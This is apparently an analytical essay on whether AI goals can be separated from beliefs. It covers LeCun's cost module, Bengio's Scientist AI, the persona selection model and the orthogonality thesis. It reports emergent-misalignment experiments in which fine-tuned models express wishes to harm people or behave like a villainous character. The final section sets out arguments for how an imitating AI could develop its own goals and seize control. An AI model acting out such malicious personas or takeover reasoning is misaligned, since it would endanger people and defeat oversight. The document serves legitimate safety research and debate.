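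Byrnes says that people imitate each other because they want to, consciously or not. When someone we admire takes up skateboarding, we become more likely to try it, and when someone we despise takes it up, we become less likely to. A base model has no such preference. It learns from the diaries of both skateboarders and will continue either one. He thinks "hallucination" is a better word than it first seems for an LLM inventing a book title, because a base model's output is close to what it expects to see on the page.

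One reader objected that people absorb a great deal from their culture without reward. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that culture passes on ways of thinking as well as facts, and the reader suggested that infants might learn from their culture that hidden objects still exist. If kindness also spread this way, as something children take for granted, it might not depend on reward.

Byrnes doubted the example because a study had found that chicks that had never met another animal behave as if hidden objects still exist. His main reply was that people in every culture know they can be either kind or cruel, so nobody is kind just because cruelty never occurred to them. He thinks any explanation of why someone chooses kindness has to involve what they want. The reader accepted most of this but still wondered whether early imitation shapes the social drives themselves.

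Byrnes's reply works better for choices than for habits. People who move to another region often pick up its accent without meaning to, and sometimes without liking it. He can say that they unconsciously want to fit in, but if an unconscious wish can explain every case of copying, the claim becomes very hard to test. The skateboarding example is more useful because it leads to a testable prediction. If copying depends on what people want, it should vary with how they feel about the person they copy.

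Byrnes's account also has to explain why people keep values that no longer bring them approval. He says that social drives first led him to think integrity was good, but that he now feels some motivation to act with integrity even when he couldn't be caught. Under the simple update rule, the value of honesty would slowly fall if years of unobserved honesty brought no reward. But Byrnes also thinks the brain can reward a thought. When someone short of salt considers eating a salty cracker, a part of the brain that learns from experience predicts salt, and the brainstem, which monitors the body's needs, makes the idea attractive before they eat it. If the thought of being an honest person can be rewarding in a similar way, honesty could keep its value even when nobody is watching.

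### Designs with a separate place for goals

Yann LeCun has proposed an architecture that deliberately separates prediction from motivation. *ARYA* lists six modules: a perception module that works out the current situation, a world model that predicts what could happen next, an actor that proposes actions, a cost module that evaluates the outcomes, a short-term memory that keeps track of events, and a configurator that sets up the other modules for the task. LeCun regards the world model as the most complex part, and wants it to predict an abstract description of the future instead of every pixel. A driving system could then predict that a car will turn without predicting how each nearby leaf will move.

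The system's goals are in the cost module. In Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, this module outputs a single number that measures the agent's discomfort. One part of it, the intrinsic cost, is fixed by the designers, and training can't change it. It covers such things as damage to the agent and violations of hard-coded rules. The other part, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic costs. A simple version of the planner would choose the actions $a_1, \dots, a_T$ that minimise

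$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} I(\hat s_t) + K(\hat s_T),$$

where $\hat s_t$ is the situation that the world model predicts at step $t$, $I$ is the intrinsic cost and $K$ is the critic's estimate of the costs still to come.

Suppose a car is approaching a junction, and the world model predicts a 1% chance that another driver will ignore the stop sign and cause a crash. If a crash costs 1,000 and slowing down costs 1, carrying on has an expected cost of 10, so the planner slows down. An imitator trained on recordings of careful drivers could learn to do the same. In LeCun's design, though, an engineer could raise the cost of a crash without retraining the part that predicts other drivers.

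This is close to model-based RL, with cost as negative reward and the critic as the value function. The main difference is that LeCun's agent can apply its intrinsic cost to imagined situations, whereas Byrnes's agent has to learn from experience which situations bring reward. LeCun's arrangement demands more of the designers, who have to write a fixed rule that finds "damage" or "a broken rule" in a description of the world that the world model learns for itself. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) adds that culture, norms and other people influence the agent by changing the critic. So LeCun's agent could learn from its culture which actions lead to discomfort, but it couldn't acquire a new kind of discomfort.

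LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to found AMI Labs, which is developing world models. In March 2026, Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* reported that it had raised $1.03 billion. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said it was starting with fundamental research and wouldn't release a product within three months, as an ordinary AI startup might. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* found no definite date for a first world model. LeCun was still calling LLMs a dead end in July, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). Investors' backing isn't evidence that his approach can reach the abilities LLMs already have.

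Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, wants to leave the goals out. He and his colleagues proposed "Scientist AI" in 2025, a system meant to explain and predict the world without trying to change it. One part generates theories that could explain the data, and another answers questions by weighing what those theories predict. For a question $x$ and data $D$, the ideal probability of an answer $y$ is

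$$P(y \mid x, D) = \sum_{T} P(T \mid D)\, P(y \mid x, T),$$

where $T$ runs over the theories. In Dana's case, such a system would supply the 60% and she would supply the 10.

A base model also predicts without receiving a reward, but it predicts what people would write. If most people on a plumbing forum blame the washer, a base model will probably give the same answer. Scientist AI is supposed to treat their posts as claims that may or may not be true, and to estimate separately whether the washer has worn out. This would remove the reason for it to adopt the writers' motives.

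Inventing new sciences also means deciding which experiments to run and which half-formed idea to work on next. Those decisions are actions, and Byrnes has argued that a system may need to explore ideas in pursuit of a goal before it can think well enough to do this. Supporters of Bengio's plan could answer that people can make the decisions, or that a system can choose whichever experiment would best distinguish its theories. Choosing experiments this way would require a planner again, though one with a very limited aim. Bengio's original proposal was a research plan, and LawZero, a non-profit he launched in 2025, is working on the design.

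### Goals that belong to a character

By contrast, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches an LLM to simulate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional heroes and fictional robots. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character. They list Byrnes among the people who had discussed the idea before.

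*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as whatever stays the same across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends can still be one persona. The paper warns that post-training may assemble the Assistant from pieces of many speakers, and that the Assistant could then inherit values its developers never chose.

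In the persona selection model, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. If $h$ is a possible character, and training rewards the reply $y$ to the prompt $x$, then

$$P(h \mid x, y) \propto P(h)\, P(y \mid x, h).$$

The formula explains a result called emergent misalignment. Researchers trained a model to put security flaws into code that users had asked for, and in unrelated conversations it began to express a wish to harm people. The following example uses invented numbers to show how the formula applies.

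| Character | Probability at first | Chance of adding a flaw unasked | After one example | After two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled and helpful | 94% | 0.1% | 8.6% | 0.03% |
| Careless | 5% | 10% | 45.7% | 16.7% |
| Malicious | 1% | 50% | 45.7% | 83.3% |

A helpful character would also write flawed code if the user asked for it, perhaps to teach a security class, so the reply is little evidence of which character is speaking. When researchers changed the prompts this way but kept the same code, the model didn't become broadly misaligned.

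Beliefs, manner and goals change together in these experiments. A model trained to use old-fashioned bird names answered other questions as if it lived in the nineteenth century, and said that the United States had 38 states. Another model learned to talk like the good Terminator of the second film, but behaved like the evil one when told that the year was 1984, when the first film is set. The date determined which character the model simulated, and so changed the character's goals, whereas Dana would add a new date to her world model without changing what she valued.

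Training a model on descriptions of a character can also change the model's behaviour. Researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. They never showed it any of Pangolin's responses, but it answered in German when told to answer as Pangolin. A person, by contrast, can read many times that someone else speaks German without feeling any urge to speak it.

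Studies of networks' internal activity support the claim that these characters come from pretraining. Anthropic's work on *persona vectors* identified patterns of activity that control character traits. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that such patterns form early in pretraining and that the early versions can still steer the finished model. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that emotions are as easy to detect in the activity of base models as in that of post-trained models. Marks and colleagues cite a study of GPT-4o in which the internal feature with the strongest control over emergent misalignment also responded to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text.

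### How much of the behaviour the character explains

In the comments on *the persona selection model*, one reader objected that the theory could have explained the opposite results just as easily. Most people who write insecure code are careless, so a model that stayed friendly after training on such code would also have seemed to fit. A member of the Anthropic team replied that the training examples didn't look careless. About a sixth of them added an unrequested command that gives every user of the computer full access to a file, and the few lines the model had to fill in always contained a flaw.

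The table shows why "always" matters. A careless programmer with a 10% chance of leaving a flaw would leave two in a row 1% of the time, and the malicious one 25% of the time. By the same arithmetic, hundreds of examples should make the model almost certain that the Assistant is malicious, but the team member said broadly malicious behaviour remains quite rare in these models. Training seems to move a model in the direction the formula predicts, but not nearly as far. The critic admitted the bird names were harder to explain away, and asked for predictions made in advance, which would be a better test than explaining known results.

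The measurements have weaknesses too. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) notes that the usual test relies on a small set of questions, fixed thresholds and another LLM as the judge, and that critics have called it unrealistic. However, another team using the same test found that its judge agreed with each of two human raters more than 90% of the time on whether an answer was misaligned.

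Besides selecting a different character, harmful training may damage a model's ability to portray characters in general. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), researchers gave questionnaires to models in various roles. After harmful fine-tuning, the models chose extreme ratings more often and answered less consistently when asked the same question again in the same role. In one large model, the internal differences between characters had also become simpler.

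Marks and colleagues say they don't know how complete their account is. At one extreme, the LLM has alien goals of its own and merely plays the Assistant. At the other, the LLM is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals. In between, a simple mechanism might switch between characters in a way that serves a goal none of them has. For example, if developers train a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to play a character who lies. Or it might switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020, in which case the system deceives the user although no character is lying.

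One of their experiments makes a strict version of the operating-system view hard to hold. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message that broke off just before the result of a coin flip. If the coin came up heads, the user would give it a harmless probability problem, and if it came up tails, the user would ask it to help poison a city's water. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the base model usually gave the two about equal chances. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected text that was meant to be the user's. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may have spread to everything the model writes, but they don't rule out that the LLM has acquired preferences itself.

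*A new paper and microsite about self-models and identity in AIs* questions whether selection is the right picture. People can reflect on evidence about their own past behaviour, and we wouldn't normally describe this as choosing from a fixed set of personalities. The same may become true of AIs as they get more opportunity to reflect.

How long the account stays accurate depends mainly on RL. RL can produce goal-directed behaviour without any human characters to draw on, as it did when AlphaGo Zero learned to pursue victory. Marks and colleagues argue that a pretrained model can more easily adapt a character that already pursues goals. They expect this to hold less well if post-training grows enormously or takes models into settings unlike anything in human text, though they hadn't noticed the account becoming less accurate during 2025, when post-training grew a great deal. One commenter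 expected heavy RL to gradually distort the Assistant, for instance by stretching what it counts as honest whenever honesty gets in the way of a task. The goals would then still belong to a descendant of the Assistant, but one that might no longer resemble anyone in the training text.

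## Whether beliefs and goals can be separated

Dana keeps her beliefs and goals in separate parts of memory, while a language model's design has no such division. People who expect AGI to work like Dana often assume that a capable mind needs separate parts for beliefs and goals. Others think that real minds, including human ones, are only roughly divided this way.

### What the orthogonality thesis claims

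The best-known claim is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine aliens who offer people a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip they make. Nobody would find the problem intellectually strange. People would estimate how many paperclips each plan would produce, choose a plan with a high estimate, and remember to keep growing food in the meantime. An AI could reason the same way without being paid, because making paperclips is its goal.

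Some goals are hard in themselves, or even impossible, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. The strong form of the orthogonality thesis is that a goal adds no other difficulty, so an AI that wants paperclips needn't be more complicated or less efficient than one that wants people to flourish. It would be false if, for example, an AI could keep wanting paperclips only because of a defect that stopped it from noticing how pointless they are and also made it a worse planner.

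Yudkowsky also draws on David Hume, who observed that nobody seems able to derive what ought to be from facts alone. We can find out whether it is sunny without deciding whether it would be better to be outdoors. A paperclip maximiser could work entirely with questions of fact, such as how many paperclips a plan would produce. It could even predict what people will say about right and wrong without using those predictions to choose its goals.

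All this concerns what could exist. As Yudkowsky says, the thesis requires only one possible agent for each combination, and some designs can't take every goal. It therefore doesn't imply that minds have separable parts. An AI might want paperclips because that wish runs through everything it has learned, with no component that anyone could swap out. It helps to ask three questions:

1. Can anyone build a mind whose beliefs and goals are separate parts?
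2. Would such a mind be efficient, compared with one that mixes them?
3. Does training produce separate parts when nobody has built them in?

People have already built systems for narrow tasks that keep beliefs and goals separate. An engineer can make a chess program play to lose by reversing the sign of the scores it uses to choose moves, without changing the rules it uses for how a knight moves. Questions about the efficiency and training of such systems are harder to settle.

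### Goals that change with understanding

Jessica Taylor, who proposed quantilization, argued against the strong form of the orthogonality thesis in 2024. Her "obliqueness thesis" is that agents' values change as they become more intelligent, but don't all end up the same. She doesn't think agents divide neatly into beliefs, which reasoning improves, and goals, which it doesn't change.

One of her reasons is that people state their goals in terms of what they think exists. Someone who values free will and then studies physics may no longer be sure what they were valuing. They can try to translate the old goal into their new picture of the world, but if the old and new pictures don't match piece by piece, several translations are possible and the facts don't determine which is right. Whichever they choose, learning about the world has changed their goal. Some goals also require certain abilities.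 For example, an animal that can't do mathematics won't care about elegant proofs.

Taylor's most technical argument uses logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. Some statements can never be proved or disproved, and the method can end up giving these almost any probability. These probabilities, or beliefs, resemble goals because nothing forces them to a particular value. But the method also keeps revising them to fit the other probabilities it assigns, which a fixed goal wouldn't allow. An advanced mind might therefore contain a lot that is neither a pure belief nor a fixed goal.

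A defender of the orthogonality thesis could accept much of this. The strong form already makes an exception for goals that are hard to work with, and Taylor herself finds something like a paperclip maximiser coherent. Her arguments are stronger against the idea that a mind's goals stay fixed while its beliefs improve, though how much they weaken it is unclear. She guesses that intelligence and values are about 3 degrees apart, which is close to full convergence, while one reader guessed 60. She admits she doesn't know exactly what the number measures.

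### Different beliefs, same choices

Taylor gives another argument that she considers weaker, based on an idea of the alignment researcher Abram Demski. In the standard model of rational choice, an agent gives a probability $p(s)$ to each state $s$ the world might be in, and a utility $u(s,a)$ to taking action $a$ in that state. It chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Now multiply each probability by a positive factor $f(s)$, chosen so that the new probabilities still add up to 1, and divide each utility by the same factor. The factors cancel:

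$$\sum_s \big[p(s)\,f(s)\big]\,\frac{u(s,a)}{f(s)} = \sum_s p(s)\,u(s,a).$$

Suppose Ann and Bob can bet on tomorrow's weather. Ann thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely. Bet A gives her 2 units of utility if it rains, and bet B gives her 3 if it stays dry. Bob's probabilities are Ann's multiplied by 1.6 for rain and 0.4 for dry weather, and his utilities are hers divided by the same numbers.

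| | Probability (rain, dry) | Bet A pays | Bet B pays | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.5, 0.5 | 2, 0 | 0, 3 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Bob | 0.8, 0.2 | 1.25, 0 | 0, 7.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Both choose B, although Bob thinks it will probably rain. Evidence about tomorrow doesn't make their choices differ either. Suppose they both see a clear evening sky, which is three times as likely before a dry day as before a wet one. Ann's probability of rain drops to 25% and Bob's to 57%. Bet B is now 4.5 times as good as bet A for each of them.

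This works only if the weather affects how much Bob values a prize, so that the same prize is worth less to him than to Ann when it rains and more when it's dry. If we assumed that the weather doesn't change how much anyone values a prize, we could infer people's probabilities from their choices among bets. That assumption is often sensible, but the choices don't prove it.

### What an observer can learn from behaviour

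The agents in that example choose rationally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, considered agents who might not. In their model, a person has a reward function $R$, which scores actions in each situation, and a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into a policy $\pi$, a complete rule for what the person does:

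$$p(R) = \pi.$$

An observer sees only the policy, and for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. When Ahmed queues for ice cream, the obvious explanation is that he likes ice cream and plans sensibly. His behaviour fits equally well if he hates ice cream and plans so badly that he always does what he least wants. He might also want nothing and have a planner that produces the same behaviour whatever the reward, or he might find it rewarding to do exactly what he does in every situation. The proof holds even for an observer who already knows what Ahmed would do in every situation, so watching him for longer doesn't help.

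The obvious explanation of Ahmed's behavior is probably not the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both adds only a few symbols, so the Ahmed who hates ice cream is about as simple as the one who likes it. Describing the Ahmed who wants nothing takes little more than describing his policy. A believable account is probably longer, though the argument for this is not a proof. It has to state how strong each of his biases is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to get such details right.

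Yet people usually agree about what someone in an ice cream queue wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about what others tend to want and how rational they are, and that nobody could have learned these assumptions from behaviour alone.

Both results limit what an observer can infer from choices, but neither shows that a mind lacks separate parts, since different designs can produce the same choices. LeCun's proposed driving system would have a cost module that an engineer could inspect, even though someone watching the car from the pavement could explain its driving with many other costs.

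Changing one part can also reveal a difference that didn't show in the choices. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and Ann and Bob correct their probabilities as Dana did, by moving them towards how often it rains. Ann stays at 50%, while Bob drops from 80% to 50%. Then someone doubles the prize for bet A. Ann values A at 2 and B at 1.5, so she switches to A. For Bob, A is now worth $0.5 \times 2.5 = 1.25$ and B is worth $0.5 \times 7.5 = 3.75$, so he stays with B. If he had kept his old probability, he would have switched too.

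### Goals written as predictions

Active inference, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of the brain, uses the similarity between beliefs and goals more directly. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) explains that the theory is meant to work without reward. The agent's goals are "prior preferences", a probability distribution over what it will observe, and it acts to make its observations match that distribution. On this account, a cold person "expects" to be warm and puts on a coat to make the expectation come true.

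Suppose Dana's preferred distribution $\tilde p$ gives 90% to having an ice cream and 10% to going without. Her forecast $q$, if she queues, is 60% and 40%. The theory scores a plan partly by the divergence between its forecast and the preferred distribution:

$$0.6 \log_2 \frac{0.6}{0.9} + 0.4 \log_2 \frac{0.4}{0.1} \approx 0.45 \text{ bits}.$$

If she goes to the pond and gets no ice cream, the divergence is $\log_2(1/0.1) \approx 3.3$ bits, so on this measure she queues. The 90% works as a goal, even though it is written as a belief. If it were her actual forecast, she would expect to get ice cream wherever she went and would have no reason to queue. And if she lowered it whenever the van sold out, she would lose her taste for ice cream. So Dana still needs two sets of numbers, corrected in different ways. Byrnes similarly complains that active inference encourages researchers to blend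 beliefs with desires and plans, when he thinks the way to avoid wishful thinking is to keep them apart.

How researchers specify the preferences also matters. By the measure above, a guaranteed ice cream scores 0.15 bits, slightly worse than a 90% chance of one. With a "hard" goal, which puts all the probability on getting the ice cream, the guaranteed one would score better. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* compares hard and soft goals and notes that researchers have largely overlooked how to specify preferences.

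Active inference and control as inference both treat choosing an action as a probability calculation. Control as inference keeps an accurate model of the world and adds reward as a separate factor, while active inference puts the preferences into the model, which then tends to predict that the agent will get what it prefers. *On the Relationship Between Active Inference and Control as Inference* (2020), by Beren Millidge and colleagues, concludes that active inference gives up some freedom because it no longer strictly separates the accurate model from the goals. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) treats the two approaches as different ways of implementing one symmetry between beliefs and preferences. The ease of moving between them is a reason not to infer much about the brain's structure from either notation.

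### What a clean split costs

Millidge's doubts about separability are practical. In *orthogonality is expensive* (2023), he accepts that engineers could design an AI for any goal. His doubts are about being able to give any goal to an AI that is already running, which requires a world model, a planner and a reward function that engineers can swap independently. He thinks this flexibility takes so many resources that we shouldn't expect it by default.

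A delivery robot works in a building with 100 rooms, each with four doors. A map of where every door leads has 400 entries. With the map and a planner, the robot can go anywhere, but it has to work out a route for each trip. If it only ever goes to the post room, it can instead store which door to take from each room, which requires 100 entries and no planning. This list works well until someone moves the post room, and then most of its entries may be useless. With more than four possible destinations, the map takes less space than a separate list for each one, but looking up a door is still quicker than planning a route.

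In *deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization*, Millidge calls planning on the spot "direct optimisation" and calls learning answers in advance and reusing them "amortised optimisation", because the work of finding good answers is spread over many later uses. Most modern machine learning is amortised, including a language model's forward pass. Many successful systems use both, as AlphaGo did by combining learned guesses with search. People also use both, planning when a problem is new and important and otherwise acting largely on habit.

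Even Dana's design doesn't fully separate beliefs from goals, because it stores some of its conclusions. Once she has joined the queue and lost the points for waiting, the value of standing there is her chance of an ice cream times 10. That is 5 points when the chance is 50%, and 6 when it is 60%. If her value function has stored the 5, it is out of date as soon as she learns the new fact. Only the reward function is purely about goals, because a stored value also depends on how the world works.

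Several readers objected that Millidge had misstated the orthogonality thesis, which concerns only what is possible. He agreed that he needed another name and suggested "well-factoredness". The objection doesn't affect his argument about how much computation is needed. But he gives no figure for how fast that amount rises with generality, and he says that the future of AI depends on this. If generality takes a very large amount of computation, we might get many narrow systems instead of one general one.

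### What a general agent has to know

A mixed design saves the most when the system has only a few things to do. An AGI would have many things to do, even if it had a single final goal. Founding a new science, for example, involves building instruments, raising money and persuading colleagues. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that can pursue enough different goals must have learned how its world works, whatever its architecture and training.

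Their agent receives a goal made of steps, such as reaching one state and then another. For every goal of up to $n$ steps, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. Let $P$ be the true probability that some action leads from one state to another. Someone who can see only what the agent does when given various goals can calculate an estimate $\hat P$ with an error of at most

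$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The method offers the agent choices between goals. Suppose a stranger wants to learn the van's true odds by watching Dana, who knows them. He asks her to raise a hand and then queue ten times. She succeeds if she raises her left hand and gets at most $k$ ice creams, or raises her right hand and gets more than $k$. If the true chance is 60%, she has a 37% chance of getting at most five, so with $k = 5$ she raises her right hand. She has a 62% chance of getting at most six, so with $k = 6$ she raises her left. Her switch at six out of ten gives the stranger an estimate of 60%.

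If the true probability is 0.5 and the agent is perfect, goals of 51 steps guarantee an error of at most 0.1. If the agent has only a tenth of the best possible success rate, goals of 501 steps give the same guarantee. Even a fairly unreliable agent must contain a lot of information about the world if it can do long tasks at all. Richens and colleagues tested the method in a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's conditions, but the method still recovered the world's probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

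The theorem has an exception for agents that pursue only immediate results, whose behaviour may reveal nothing about these probabilities. The exception depends on which goals an agent can achieve, not on how it was trained. Current language models can complete long tasks, so it does not describe them, even though pretraining scores one token at a time.

The original proof also assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its world and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions and requires the agent to handle fewer kinds of goal. Random choices make the recovered model less accurate, but they don't let an agent avoid learning about its world. Both papers still assume a world with a finite number of states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The real world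 doesn't meet the second condition, because some changes, such as breaking an egg, can't be undone.

An agent can contain a world model in only a weak sense. The delivery robot, for example, might have no map, only a table of about 10,000 entries that lists the right door for every room and destination. If the table sends the robot east from room 7 for every destination in the north wing, the route from there to the north wing must go through the east door. Someone could reconstruct much of the building's layout from such entries. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) also notes that the term "world model" is still ambiguous, and that even a policy can count as containing one implicitly.

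The result supports the view that much of an agent's knowledge isn't tied to any one goal, since an agent that can pursue many goals needs facts that serve all of them. It provides almost no evidence that an agent's goals are separate from the rest of it, because the theorem assumes this by giving the agent its goals from outside. The proof doesn't show which goals an agent would have if nobody gave it any, or whether it would store them in one place.

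The theorem also doesn't conflict with Armstrong and Mindermann's. Richens and colleagues point out that planning finds a policy from a goal and a world model, while goal inference finds the goal from the policy and the world model. Their method finds the world model from the policy and the goals. It works because they assume the agent is reasonably competent, which is the sort of assumption about planning that Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer has to make.

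### What training seems to produce

The evidence about current language models is mixed. The model that learned old-fashioned bird names changed its beliefs along with its manner, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's coin-flip predictions look very much like wishful thinking, with a preference distorting a forecast. But users can give a model a new goal in one sentence, and it will usually pursue that goal with the same knowledge as before. A commenter on *orthogonality is expensive* suggested that models trained on human text have limited orthogonality, meaning they can pursue any goal a person might plausibly have, and guessed that some of this flexibility survives RL.

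Training might also produce a planner that nobody designed. Richens and colleagues cite studies that found signs of planning in networks without a built-in world model. Millidge thought this would be hard for a transformer, because a single forward pass has a fixed length and can't branch as a search does. Several of his readers thought he was too confident, pointing out that models also reason by writing text and reading it back, and that a programmer can add a planner to a model.

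People's beliefs and goals don't seem to separate cleanly either. *Human decision processes are not well factored* (2023), by the AI company Conjecture, describes a man whose colleague questions his idea for a new tool. His estimate of the tool's usefulness is bound up with his pride in it, so the criticism feels like an attack. He can separate the two, but only with effort and only for the question at hand. Conjecture argues that it is better to treat this as how people normally think than as noise on top of a rational design. Byrnes could reply that separate systems can still influence each other. Pride may affect which objections the man considers, for instance, even if his brain learns facts and values by different rules. We can't tell from his behaviour alone which account is right.

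### How the answers go with forecasts

People who think a capable mind must correct its beliefs and its goals in different ways will see a language model as missing something. Byrnes and LeCun both expect the replacement claim to come true, through systems with a learned world model and an explicit reward or cost. The mixture of beliefs and goals in a language model is less likely to seem a defect to those who regard separating them as a computationally demanding ideal. Millidge expects AGI to be a hybrid that mostly reuses learned answers and plans when it needs to, though he says he is very uncertain. He places shard theory, a view in alignment research, in the same camp. It holds that trained agents mainly repeat and extend behaviour that earned reward in the past, without calculating how to get more of it. Such a system could naturally be a language model with further training.

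Several people don't fit this pattern. Taylor rejects the split, but she recommends forecasting from mathematical models of limited reasoners and has said that she expected AGI to take longer than many of her former colleagues did. Supporters of active inference blend beliefs with preferences, yet they design agents around an explicit model of the world. Yudkowsky defends the strong orthogonality thesis, but he argues that a language model trained to predict text isn't limited to learning human-level abilities. Bengio wants a very clean split, with the goals left out of the machine.

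The tendency is also not logically necessary. A programmer could use a language model to predict the results of various plans and a separate program to score them, which would combine a language model with an explicit objective. Conversely, a system with a world model may store so many values and habits that its goals are no longer in one place. Richens and colleagues see their theorem as a reason to build explicit world models, since a general agent has to learn one anyway. But the theorem also removes an objection to language models, because a system can acquire a world model without anyone designing one.

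Some observations would favour the forecast of world models with explicit objectives:

- Engineers give a trained agent a new cost function, and it pursues the new goal well at once, in settings as varied as those that language models handle.
- Language models keep failing at goals that are rare in human text and in their RL training, even when they can state all the relevant facts.
- Agents with explicit planners improve faster than language models for the same computing power, particularly where no automatic check can supply a reward.

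Others would favour language models with further training:

- Language models take on longer and less well-defined work without a separate planner, including work that requires new concepts.
- Developers of world models increasingly replace planning with learned responses because these give better results for the money.
- Models whose beliefs and preferences visibly affect each other do as well on hard research problems as systems that keep the two apart.

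If researchers found a clean division inside a language model that let them change its goals without changing its beliefs, that would be good evidence that the two can be separated. But it would also make the replacement claim less likely to be true, because ordinary training would already have produced the structure that a new architecture was supposed to provide.

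## What each answer implies for safety

If imitation alone could produce AGI, we would have a simple reason to expect it not to kill everyone. No human has ever taken complete control of humanity, and very few people would let humanity die out if they had that control. An AI that did both would be a terrible imitation of a person. Cohen and Hutter, of UC Berkeley and Google DeepMind, published this argument in *AI Magazine* in November 2025. They think anyone who expects extinction has to explain in detail how the training goes wrong, because training pushes an imitator towards behaving exactly as people do.

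Their argument is about extinction after an AI takes control, and leaves out lesser harms, such as the fraud that an accurate imitation of a fraudster would still commit. The argument also assumes that the imitator stays accurate wherever people use it. A million copies of one person, thinking at a hundred times normal speed, would be in a situation nobody has been in, so there are no recordings of what a person would do there. The argument is therefore more convincing for an imitator that does someone's ordinary job than for a sealed datacentre full of them.

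### Six arguments that an imitator could take over

Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments that imitation learning would still lead to an AI takeover. They restate each argument and fill in gaps, because most come from informal posts. Most involve a process inside the imitator that develops its own goal and takes control of the output.

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that good prediction requires choosing what to think about. He argued that whatever makes those choices has the goal of accurate prediction, and that it could achieve this goal, like almost any other, better with the whole world's resources. Cohen and Hutter reply that these choices have only ever affected the calculation in progress. Suppose an inner process chooses between rereading a question about a dripping tap and recalling how taps work. It may have a lot of information about the world, but everything it has observed fits a simple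 theory in which its choice affects one prediction and nothing else. A theory in which the choice also changes the outside world is more complicated, and the process has no evidence for it. This reply is good for a model in training but weaker for a model that works for weeks and receives people's answers to its messages, because that model has evidence that its output affects them.

Christiano's argument, from 2016, concerns a predictor that considers a huge range of explanations for its data, as Solomonoff induction does. One explanation is that intelligent beings in another universe are producing the data. They copy our world perfectly until a well-timed "mistake" would serve their interests, and a predictor that believed in them would reproduce the mistake. But the beings would have to pick out our world, and the right place in it, from all the worlds they might copy. That takes as many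 bits as it does in an explanation without them. The two explanations differ only in how they specify which worlds are worth copying. If a direct description of those worlds takes $d$ bits, and a description of beings who would choose them takes $b$ bits, the odds against the beings are

$$2^{\,b-d} \text{ to } 1.$$

Cohen and Hutter are confident that $b$ is larger, but they don't calculate either number, so this remains unsettled for an ideal predictor. Christiano thought only that the argument might apply to the AI people will actually build. The argument is less worrying for a trained network, which evaluates far fewer explanations.

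In 2019 David Krueger pointed out that "do this as well as possible" is often a simpler idea than "do this as a person would". An imitator might learn the simpler one, and the best way to do almost anything may begin with seizing control. Cohen and Hutter answer that nobody in the training data behaves like that. Suppose a perfect planner can be described in 1,000 fewer bits than a human one, but gives each recorded action half the probability that the human one does. After $n$ actions, the odds in favour of the perfect planner are $2^{1000-n}$ to 1. The odds are even after 1,000 actions and $2^{100}$ to 1 against the perfect planner after 1,100, and a language model trains on trillions of tokens. This argument works for a fully trained imitator. But Krueger has suggested that a network might suddenly learn to plan and only later learn the limits of human planning, which would make it dangerous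 for a while. That risk seems small if developers don't let the model act until training is over.

In a 2022 story by Branwen, a model comes to believe that it is the AI in a tale about an AI takeover, and it continues the tale. He thought this plausible enough to discuss but not likely. Cohen and Hutter reply that the human author of such a tale doesn't know how to take over the world, so an imitation of the author would describe a takeover vaguely, and the plan wouldn't work even if a program carried out the character's actions on the internet. Their reply holds for an imitator that knows no more than a writer does, but it is weaker for one that combines the knowledge of thousands of specialists, which is what optimists about imitation hope to build.

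In 2023 Yudkowsky argued that a system able to imitate people's planning must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter accept this but deny that the ability is dangerous by itself. A planner needs a goal, a list of possible actions and an account of their effects. When the imitator predicts how a plumber will stop a leak, its planner works with the plumber's goal and tools. If it predicts a plan that involves sending emails, it has only written values into a computer's memory, and nothing has sent the emails. They are right about where the goal comes from, but their point about emails is weaker in practice because developers now connect models to email accounts and web browsers.

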